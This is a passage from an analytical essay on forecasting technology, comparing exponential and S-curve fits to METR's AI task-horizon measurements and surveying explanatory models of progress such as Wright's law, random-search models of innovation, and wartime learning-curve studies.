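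METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an early model and a recent one. The single sigmoid minimises errors in minutes, so the early models, whose horizons were only seconds or minutes long, hardly count. For example, a logistic curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025 that passes close to METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes on the version of the data used here) and GPT-5.1 Codex Max (173 minutes) has to double about every 70 days in its early part. Traced back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes, roughly 75 times as long. This miss is small in minutes, so it barely affects the error in the table.

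The sigmoid fits about a year of data very well but the five years before that very badly. Someone who cares only about the recent trend might accept this, but their evidence for a midpoint would then come from a handful of models released over fifteen months.

### Many S-curves that look like one exponential

Ge and colleagues prove a more general result for an ability that is the product of k components, each on an S-curve of the same steepness, with midpoints spaced evenly in time. The product first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly as each component passes its midpoint, and levels off after the last. If each component alone grows at a rate g while it is small, four of them multiplied together first grow at 4g. The rate then drops to 3g, 2g and g, and finally towards zero. In a short or noisy record, this slowing growth can easily look like a steady exponential.

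A curve whose growth rate only ever falls should not look exponential over a long record. In METR's record, the growth rate has risen instead. On an enlarged set of 228 tasks, METR found a doubling time of about 197 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The two-component model that Ge and colleagues fitted can account for this because reasoning multiplies ability by one plus a growing term. That factor stays near one at first and adds to the growth rate only once reasoning is good enough to matter. A series of such components could keep an exponential going, or even speed it up, for as long as new ones arrive. This is a more exact form of Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, and it has the same gap, because nothing in the model produces the next component. Ge and colleagues say so, and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another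 breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming.

Their date for the reasoning midpoint is also of the least reliable kind, because it lies more than six months after the last data point. They had to infer a slowdown from growth that had not yet slowed.

### Testing the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so the midpoint of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling that later measurements can test. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, and doubling that gives a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

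METR's enlarged task set gives different horizons for the same models. It raised o3 to 121 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 214. The same interpolation puts the midpoint value at about 163 minutes and the ceiling at 5.4 hours. (This assumes that the midpoint would keep its date, which a new fit might not confirm.)

| Model | Task set | Horizon, in hours | 95% interval | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
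| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Original | 2.9 | 1.4 to 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | about 12 | 5 to 66 | 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Enlarged | about 16 | at the edge of the reliable range | 5.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling on the original tasks when the paper appeared. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, but its list of models stops a month before METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025. That result alone did not refute the ceiling, because its interval extended well below 3.4 hours, and on the enlarged task set the model was almost exactly at the ceiling.

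Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the model, more than twice the sigmoid's ceiling, although the lower end of the interval still touched that ceiling. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gave a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR published that figure in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

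METR then introduced longer and harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is five times the higher of the two ceilings. The horizon had doubled about three times since June 2025, but a logistic curve past its midpoint can double less than once more.

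The change of tasks could in principle account for this, but the November tasks would have had to inflate horizons about fivefold for the corrected result to fall back under the ceiling. None of METR's earlier revisions was nearly that large. Between the original and the enlarged task set, the largest upward revision was 55%, for GPT-5, and the estimates for some older models went down.

The exponential from 2025 was also wrong, but its forecast was too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, a doubling every seven months gives roughly seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of what METR measured. METR had noted in its paper that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the headline forecast used the slower rate. Even in July 2026, when the exponential and the two-component model were supposed to diverge, both were already too low. Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking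 doubling times, but 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for the period since 2024. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but it gives no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

### How much the tasks decide

A fixed set of tasks can't show how much models have improved once they solve nearly all of it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. As models solve more of the tasks, small choices in the analysis start to matter. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, which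 alters the shape of the curve as well as its height.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line without changing its slope. It would shift a fitted ceiling by the same factor, so it cannot make the sigmoid fit better. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and could arise if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. The published data do not allow a test of this.

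All these horizons also come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. The November update included some tasks that need judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Real work gives lower figures as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, from a far lower level than the benchmark shows. (The estimate is crude,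 since both horizons lie at or below the short end of the tasks used.)

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam looks at the stricter standard of 80% success and finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that benchmark-based projections are 33 to 41 times too long, and that the gap has been widening. If he is right, the correct curve for the benchmark may not describe the work that people care about. Real tasks could also follow the same kind of curve with a delay, but seven months of data from one company are too few to tell which is true.

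For METR's own tasks, the measurements are strong evidence against a ceiling of three to five hours but provide very little evidence about higher ceilings. At 27 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would lie less than 3% below the exponential, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model, which ran from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of curve still makes a large practical difference. AI would reach tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2029 on the seven-month trend, in about September 2027 on the 3.6-month trend starting from 27 hours, and never on the sigmoid of February 2026.

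## What an explanation of a trend has to supply

An explanation of a trend has to describe its mechanism, the parts and activities that together produce the trend, in enough detail to work out what would change it. More measurements may eventually show which curve AI time horizons follow, but even the right curve would not explain why AI models can do increasingly long tasks.

The philosopher Karl Popper held, in a passage quoted on the blog Farnam Street, that to explain an event is to deduce it from universal laws and specific starting conditions. A thread breaks, for example, because it can carry only one pound and someone has hung two pounds on it. On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form, as Jordan (1963) notes in *Philosophy and Ideology*. But a deduction can have this form without explaining a trend. Moore's law and this year's transistor count together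 imply next year's count, but the deduction doesn't explain why chips improve.

Philosophers who study mechanisms want to know how the change comes about. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave an influential definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. One of their main examples was how one nerve cell passes a signal to the next.

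In a social mechanism, the parts are people and organisations. In the 1990s the sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg divided such mechanisms into three steps. A social situation shapes what individuals believe and want, the individuals act accordingly, and their actions combine into a new situation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) draws on their work to criticise forecasts about AI, and cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. Customers hear that a sound bank is failing and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. A record of rumours and bank failures would show only that the two go together. Someone who knows the mechanism can also see why deposit insurance helps, since insured customers have no reason to rush to withdraw.

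### An epidemic and its curve

Suppose each infected person infects three others within five days, and nobody is immune. One case leads to 3 new ones after five days, 9 after ten and 27 after fifteen. A statistician who knew nothing about infection could fit an exponential to these counts and forecast next week's cases as well as an epidemiologist.

The epidemiologist also knows that the growth is exponential because cases produce more cases. Let R be the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune, here 3, and let p be the immune share of the population. Each case then infects only R · (1 − p) others, because the rest are immune. New cases stop increasing when this number falls to 1, which happens at p = 1 − 1/R, here two thirds of the population.

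| Situation | People each case infects | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is immune | 3 | Double every 3.2 days |
| 40% are immune | 1.8 | Double every 5.9 days |
| Nobody is immune, but people halve their contacts | 1.5 | Double every 8.5 days |
| Two thirds are immune | 1 | Stay constant |
| 80% are immune | 0.6 | Halve every 6.8 days |

The fitted exponential gives only the first row. It has no term for immunity or contacts, so the statistician cannot use it to predict when growth will stop or what a vaccine would do.

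Epidemiologists can also estimate R without looking at the curve. If an infected person meets ten people a day, passes on the infection in 6% of meetings and stays infectious for five days, R is 10 × 0.06 × 5 = 3. So they can calculate the turning point in the first weeks, long before growth in cases slows. The calculation may be wrong, because people don't mix evenly, immunity can fade, and frightened people stay at home. But epidemiologists can check each assumption behind it and replace those that fail.

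### Six requirements for a model of technological development

A predictive model of technology should do for its trend what the epidemic model does, and it has to cope with some difficulties that the simple epidemic model ignores. It should:

1. produce the form of the curve;
2. derive the rate from things that people can measure independently of the trend;
3. give the conditions under which the trend ends;
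4. account for technologies that improve slowly or not at all;
5. remain valid when policy or investment changes;
6. allow for people acting on the forecast itself.

The form of the curve separates a singularity from ordinary growth, so a model that assumes the form leaves the main question unanswered. Kurzweil got exponential growth by assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Modis's S-curves have a similar defect when he applies them to all of history. Fisher and Severini object that such a model must both assume the decisive events and explain them.

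The rate needs independent evidence because anyone can choose a constant that reproduces a known trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, analysed the cost records of 66 technologies. In their data, the cost of hard disks fell by about 44% a year, that of solar modules by about 10% and that of electric cookers by about 2%. Learning from experience does not explain these differences, because engineers do it in all three industries. Disks and cookers must differ in some other way, and with a good theory, researchers would know what to measure, besides prices, to find that difference.

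Nobody can be sure of knowing every condition a trend depends on. Jordan says this is why trend forecasts are unreliable, and adds that a longer forecast leaves more time for conditions to change. So a model can only be expected to include the known conditions. Vinge did this for hardware when he made its progress depend on automating chip design.

Technologies that fail to improve are a good test of an explanation because theories of progress usually start from the successes. When Farmer and Lafond wrote, coal cost about the same after inflation as it had in 1890, and the cost of American nuclear electricity had risen two- or threefold since the first plants. The price of solar modules, which came into use at about the same time as nuclear power, had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. All three industries had customers and engineers, and nuclear power had strong government support, so demand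 and effort cannot be the whole explanation.

The requirement about policy comes from the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 he criticised using relations estimated from past data to advise governments, because people's expectations and behaviour change when policy changes. For example, unemployment had often been lower in years of higher inflation. But when governments tolerated more inflation, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappeared.

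The same criticism applies to trends in technology. Researchers measured the falling cost of solar modules while governments were subsidising them, so the fitted rate does not show what would have happened without the subsidies. Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not alter, and economists usually chose people's preferences and the available technology. A theory of technological change can't treat technology as fixed, so it has to start from something more basic, such as physical limits or the way engineers search for better designs.

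Forecasts can also change what they forecast. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who predicted that capitalism would collapse from its internal faults. Capitalists could read his books and correct the faults. In technology, forecasts often help bring about what they predict, as when firms treat a forecast as a target. Jedlička thinks the expectation of a technological singularity could cause social upheaval before any such technology exists.

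A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose that an epidemic would reach 1,000 cases a day if nobody heard a forecast, and that people's caution prevents half a case for every case forecast. If the health agency announces 1,000, the result is 500. If it announces 667, the result is 1,000 − 333 = 667, and the forecast is correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that at least one forecast will be correct if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed bounds. To find that forecast, however, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

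### Popper's argument that prediction is impossible

Popper would have been suspicious of the whole project. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, the belief that history develops by discoverable laws towards a definite end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he named technical progress as one of the trends that historicists had mistaken for laws. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has since accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism.

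The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's argument from the preface to his book. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, so there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.

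Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history, and its influence on the history of technology is obvious. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply but could not know what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births.

Popper argued that future knowledge is unpredictable because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone had known in 1957 how the internet would work, that would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He admitted that this argument was not a proof, and later offered a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

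Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then of course nobody has it, but this doesn't show how much of what people will know in 2050 is unknown today. The article concedes that the past is full of unexpected discoveries and that the future probably will be too. But this is a generalisation from experience, and Popper claimed a logical proof.

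The most useful reply to Popper's premise is that people may be able to predict the rate of discovery without knowing what will be discovered. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. If a hundred independent research projects each have an even chance of success, about 50 will succeed, with a typical deviation of only 5. If everything depends on a single project, the forecast is no better than a coin toss. So a rate should be most predictable where many small improvements add up. Popper's premise remains a problem where a trend needs one particular discovery, such as the new method that Kurzweil expects to arrive whenever an old one is exhausted.

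Unforeseen discoveries can also make a forecast of a rate wrong. Malthus assumed that food production could rise by at most a constant amount per generation. This was in effect a forecast of how fast farming would improve, and it was far too low. We therefore need data to tell whether rates are predictable in practice.

Popper's preface says that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He accepted social theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions. Astronomers can predict the dates of eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human society is neither. The blog post *Revisiting Popper* (2009) finds Popper's reading of Marx unfair but agrees that no theory in sociology or economics can predict large historical changes. But Richard Hudelson, cited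 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that Popper had failed to show that there are no laws of social development.

A model that meets the six requirements would make conditional predictions, which Popper allowed. His argument is much more damaging to forecasts of a fixed date, such as 2045, because they also require predicting investment, wars and regulation.

### Hindcasting 53 technologies

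Farmer and Lafond tested how predictable the rates of change in technology costs are. Their cost records came mainly from a Santa Fe Institute database and included transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester, beer and milk. They dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because the costs showed no statistically significant fall. For the other 53, they used a method called hindcasting: they pretended to be in some past year, averaged the previous five yearly changes in cost, and extended that rate into years whose outcome they already knew. Starting from every possible year gave 8,212 hindcasts, and the main analysis used the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead.

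Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the previous year ended, so a shock shifts all later costs and the errors accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from a short record, and any mistake in it grows with every year ahead. If m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ the number of years ahead, the average squared error, measured against the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

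(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the rate. The fraction in front corrects for the fact that the size of the shocks is also estimated. The square root gives the typical error as a multiple of the technology's usual yearly shock.

| Years ahead | Typical error, using 5 past changes | Typical error, using 16 past changes |
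|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The real errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about 1.4 times as large as the table implies, because shocks in one year tend to carry over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model also matched the whole distribution of errors. Longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if each technology improves at a fairly constant rate.

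At forecast horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. The data for these horizons are thin, but general acceleration would have made progress faster than predicted.

For solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, the method gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030. The 95% range runs from 2 cents to $1.18, and there is about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The hindcasts are a reason to trust the width of this range. Expert opinion has no such check, and for several decades experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three.

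The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each complete record to decide which technologies had improved, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The database also contains only technologies whose costs somebody recorded. However, many records were poor, and better data would probably have reduced the errors. The prices of television sets, for instance, did not reflect the great improvement in their quality.

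The hindcasts refute Popper's premise if it covers the rate of progress as well as its contents. Future costs depend on future knowledge, and Farmer and Lafond forecast them with known reliability without using any information about what engineers would discover. But the method needs six years of cost data on a technology, so it can't predict inventions or what people will do with them.

The uncertainty also becomes very large over the periods that matter for the singularity. Kurzweil's 2005 book looked forty years ahead. Even for solar modules, with 33 past changes to learn from, the top of the 95% range for a forty-year forecast would be about 2,000 times the bottom.

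Farmer and Lafond assume exponential change and fit the rate to each record. They don't claim to explain the trends, and they expect causal theories to come later. Forecasting success would not be enough to identify the right theory. For example, the follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts from the experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts, and the experience curve was only slightly better.

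This near-tie is unsurprising because production of most of these technologies has grown roughly exponentially, so cumulative production rises in step with time. But the two formulas have different implications for policy. Subsidising solar panels today makes them cheaper sooner if costs fall with production, but has no effect on their future cost if costs simply fall with time. To choose between the formulas, researchers need to know what happens inside an industry when it makes more of its product.

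## Why individual technologies improve at steady rates

Economists also call the experience curve Wright's law, after the American engineer Theodore Wright, who reported it in 1936 for the labour needed to build aeroplanes. The formula is

c = a · y^(−α)

where c is the cost of the latest unit, y the number of units made so far, a the cost of the first unit and α (alpha) an exponent that sets the speed of improvement. Doubling y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give about 0.32 as a typical exponent, which makes the factor 0.8. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much.

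Wright studied factories that built one design over and over. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries, in which the designs themselves changed.

### From cumulative output to the calendar

Wright's law contains no dates, so it gives a trend over time only when combined with the growth of production. If output grows by a constant percentage a year, cumulative output ends up growing by the same percentage. Writing that growth as e^(gt) and putting it into the formula gives

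c = a · e^(−αgt)

This is Moore's law in the loose sense, with cost falling at the rate αg. With an exponent of 0.32 and production growing 30% a year, cost falls about 8% a year and halves in a little over eight years. With production growing 5% a year, cost falls about 1.5% a year and takes 44 years to halve. Each doubling of production cuts cost by the same proportion in both cases, but production doubles much sooner when it grows 30% a year.

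Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if a technology's cost falls exponentially over time while its cumulative production grows exponentially, cost will fall as a power of cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The exponent measured for each technology was close to the value Sahal's argument implies, the yearly rate of cost decline divided by the yearly growth rate of production.

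In a hindcasting comparison of six formulas, Wright's law performed best and Moore's law was only slightly behind. A formula that used annual instead of cumulative output, attributing improvement to economies of scale, did slightly worse over short periods. The formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped. Time and cumulative output had risen together so closely that their separate contributions could not be estimated.

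The two laws make different predictions when an industry stops growing. Suppose an industry's cumulative production equals 20 years of its current output, and output then stays constant. Cumulative production takes another 20 years to double, so under Wright's law with an exponent of 0.32, cost falls by only about 1% a year over that time, and more slowly afterward. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling at the old rate. An exponential fall in cost may therefore require exponential growth in production, which no industry can sustain forever.

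### Random search for a cheaper method

Wright's law does not explain why cost follows a power law (a formula in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another), or why the exponent is often near 0.32 rather than 0.1 or 1. John Muth, an American economist, proposed an explanation in 1986.

Suppose a factory tries new methods for a single process at random. Each method costs between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the factory adopts a new method only if it is cheaper than the current one. When the current cost is c, the chance that a new method is cheaper is also c, and a cheaper method costs c/2 on average. Half of all trials succeed on average when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. Each success still halves the cost on average, but takes about twice as long to find as the one before.

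The expected cost after t trials is 1/(t + 1), or 0.1 after nine trials and 0.01 after 99. Once t is large, doubling the number of trials halves the cost, which is Wright's law with an exponent of 1.

Cheap methods may also be rarer than this. Let the chance that a random method costs less than c be c^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheap one. If γ is 2, only one trial in a hundred gives a cost below 0.1, and cost falls as t^(−1/2).

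In this model, a technology improves by a constant percentage a year only if the number of trials grows by a constant percentage a year. If the number of trials per year stays constant, progress keeps slowing. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate of the trials rises.

### Components that affect one another

Most technologies have many components, and changing one often forces changes in others. A thicker brake disc, for example, may need a new calliper. In 2000, Philip Auerswald and three colleagues added these dependencies to Muth's model and simulated the result. McNerney and colleagues then simplified the model enough to solve it.

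In their version, the technology has n components, and its cost is the sum of the components' costs. A design structure matrix, a square grid with one row and one column for each component, records the links between them. A mark shows that a change in the column's component affects the row's component. Every component affects itself, so the diagonal is always full. Engineers already draw up these grids for real products, such as a car's brake system.

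Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find all the components that a change in it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum. Otherwise keep the old design.

Suppose every component affects d components, counting itself, and γ is 1. The chance that d random costs add up to less than C is then C^d/d!, as long as C is no more than 1. If d is 3 and the three components together cost 0.3, one trial in 222 succeeds. Once their cost has fallen to 0.15, only one in 1,778 does, which is eight times as rare. In general, halving the cost makes success 2^d times as rare, so the factory needs 2^d times as many trials to halve the cost again. Allowing for γ, cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)), and the exponent in Wright's law is

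α = 1/(γd)

The table uses γ = 1 and assumes that the number of trials grows in step with cumulative production.

| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost after each doubling of trials | Trials needed to halve cost | Yearly fall in cost, production growing 30% | Yearly fall in cost, production growing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 23% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times as many | 12% | 2.4% |
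| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 8% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times as many | 4% | 0.8% |

With three linked components, the model comes very close to the 80% that researchers often find. Adding more components only lengthens the early period before the power law sets in, without changing the exponent. A machine with thousands of parts can therefore improve quickly if each part affects few others. Engineers could in principle speed up future progress by designing products with fewer links between parts.

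### Bottlenecks and erratic progress

In real designs, some components have many more links than others. A component's cost can fall in a trial that starts with that component, or in one that starts with another component that affects it. It is most likely to fall in whichever of these trials changes the fewest components at once. McNerney and colleagues find that smallest number for every component and call the largest of these numbers the design complexity, d*. The exponent is then 1/(γd*), because the components with the highest number are bottlenecks, which improve most slowly and eventually make up nearly all the cost.

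On this account, a technology improves steadily when its progress averages over many bottlenecks of similar difficulty. In one simulated design with seven components, four were equally slow to improve because each required changing two components at once. These four improved at different times, so the total cost fell steadily. In another design, one component could be improved only by changing four at once, while the others required changing at most two. The cost of that component came to dominate the total, which stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply after a rare improvement. Two runs of the same simulation could therefore have very different histories.

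The model assumes that engineers learn nothing from earlier trials and that the matrix never changes, although redesigning the links is a common way to improve a product. It also allows costs to fall arbitrarily close to zero. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo 2019) adds a fixed floor to the cost formula because every process needs some energy. Like the ceiling of an S-curve, this floor is hard to estimate from past data while costs are still far above it.

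A power law is also weak evidence for random search. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, measures learning by the chance that a learner has already mastered the next situation they meet. Mistakes fall exponentially with practice if all situations are equally common, but as a power law if many are rare. A factory whose workers kept meeting unusual faults could thus follow Wright's law even if no component affected any other. Novikov concludes that three different mechanisms produce curves that can't be told apart by shape. One of his examples is the error of neural networks, which falls as a power law as developers add data and computing power.

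### Why chips improve faster than engines

McNerney's model explains cost per trial. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, set out to explain improvement per year, and they proposed

rate of improvement = K · A/d

K is the yearly growth rate of a pool of ideas that inventors in every field can draw on. d, the number of linked components, comes from McNerney and colleagues. A is the scaling exponent, which measures how strongly performance responds to changes in the size of a part.

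A blast furnace's output grows with its volume, the cube of its length, but its cost grows mainly with its surface area, the square of its length. Output per dollar is therefore proportional to length, which makes A equal to 1. Real furnaces come close to this, since doubling their capacity raises their cost by about 60%. Combustion engines also improve with size, because they lose heat through their surface, but their A is usually a little below 1. Computer chips improve as they shrink, because shorter distances make them faster and smaller transistors fit more densely. Computation per unit of volume therefore varies roughly with the inverse cube of transistor size, so making everything 10% smaller raises it by about 37%.

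Basnet and Magee estimate that A is three to four times as large for chips as for engines. Chips have improved about seven times as fast, so by their formula engines would also need about twice as many links between components. The engineer Daniel Whitney has given physical reasons to expect engines to have more links. Chips handle information at very low power, which lets designers isolate each part electrically from the others. Engines and aircraft handle a lot of power, so their parts must match one another to transmit it, and the side effects are powerful too. Limits on weight force single parts to do several jobs.

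Scaling may also explain why hard disks improved faster than electric cookers in Farmer and Lafond's data. Engineers can fit more data on a disk by shrinking the magnetic spots that store it, but shrinking a cooker does not make it boil water more cheaply.

In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), Basnet and Magee tested the role of links between parts in 27 fields of technology. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each field and counted six words that tend to appear where inventors describe conflicts between parts: prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome. Aircraft patents contained the most and CT-scanner patents the fewest. The improvement rate correlated at 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which therefore accounts for about a third of the variation between fields. That is respectable for such a crude measure, but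 inventors might also write more about disadvantages in fields that progress slowly for other reasons.

In Basnet and Magee's formula, an industry's own production and research spending do not affect its rate of improvement. They cite earlier work by Magee and Christopher Benson that found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and its number of patents. If this is right, production subsidies do little to lower costs.

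### Does production make things cheaper?

The experience curve alone cannot show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales. Suppose an industry learns nothing from production, and its costs fall 4% a year because of advances made elsewhere. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and sales would have grown 4.5% a year anyway, so production grows by 12.5% a year. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find an exponent of 4/12.5, or 0.32, and wrongly conclude that each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%. The economist William Nordhaus described this problem with a similar model in 2014.

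Experience, measured by cumulative production, is hard to separate from the passage of time because a running total grows smoothly even when output fluctuates. While US Army Air Forces procurement was expanding during the Second World War, the monthly growth of output fluctuated by about 4.7 percentage points, and that of cumulative output by only 0.6.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying the whole of American war production. The army ordered what it needed at the front, largely regardless of price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose and then fell, so it did not simply increase with time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, while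 the labour needed per car kept falling.

They assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in costs came from experience and how much from a general time trend.

| Wartime data | Size | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of war materiel | 523 products | 4% | 60% |
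| Contract prices | 7 branches of the army | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, a simple comparison of cost with experience showed costs falling by about 20% per doubling of experience, as Wright had found. The 14% in the table comes from the method Lafond and colleagues preferred, which compares month-to-month changes and includes a time trend. Without the time trend, that method gave about 16%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers allowed each branch its own trend.

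So production does seem to lower costs, but by less than a simple experience curve implies. Lafond and colleagues cannot say how. Research spending and new machinery also expanded with production during the war, so their estimate of the effect of experience includes the effects of both. They cite Peter Thompson's study of the Liberty cargo ships, which used better data on equipment and found that most of the productivity gain came from added capital. The factories mostly built fixed designs, so the results may apply less well to industries that keep redesigning their products.

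### Can learning by producing accelerate itself?

If production lowers cost and lower cost raises production, the two form a feedback loop. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Yearly output is then proportional to c^(−ε), and substituting Wright's law for c gives

dy/dt = D · y^(αε)

where D is a constant. This has the same form as the equation for the growth of knowledge, with αε in place of φ. If α is 0.2 and ε is 2, their product is 0.4, and growth slows down unless something else raises demand.

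Growth accelerates only if αε is above 1. If the exponent α is 0.2, a 1% cut in price would have to raise sales by more than 5%. This can happen while a product is taking customers from a rival, but not for long after the rival has lost them. Learning by producing can therefore speed up an industry's growth for some years, but it is unlikely to cause lasting acceleration.

### What counts as experience

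Applying Wright's law also requires deciding which units to count. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this matters for electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Industry has installed about 24 gigawatts of them, nearly all of an older alkaline type and only about one gigawatt of the newer PEM type, which uses a membrane.

Atouife and Jenkins assume that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of the core unit by 20%, so halving the cost takes just over three doublings. If the cost of PEM units depends only on their own cumulative production, it falls from $600 to $300 per kilowatt after about 9 gigawatts and $3 billion of investment. If it depends on the cumulative production of all electrolysers, the same fall requires about $60 billion at the same learning rate, because the starting total is much larger and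 each doubling takes longer.

They also separate the factory-made core unit from the supporting equipment and on-site construction. Manufacturers everywhere can copy a better factory process, but builders learn about local permits and working practices mainly by building there. American rooftop solar systems, for example, still have much higher installation and other non-hardware costs than German or Australian ones. A single curve for the whole system mixes these causes. Because the study assumes its learning rates rather than estimating them, it shows how sensitive forecasts are to these choices but not which version is correct.

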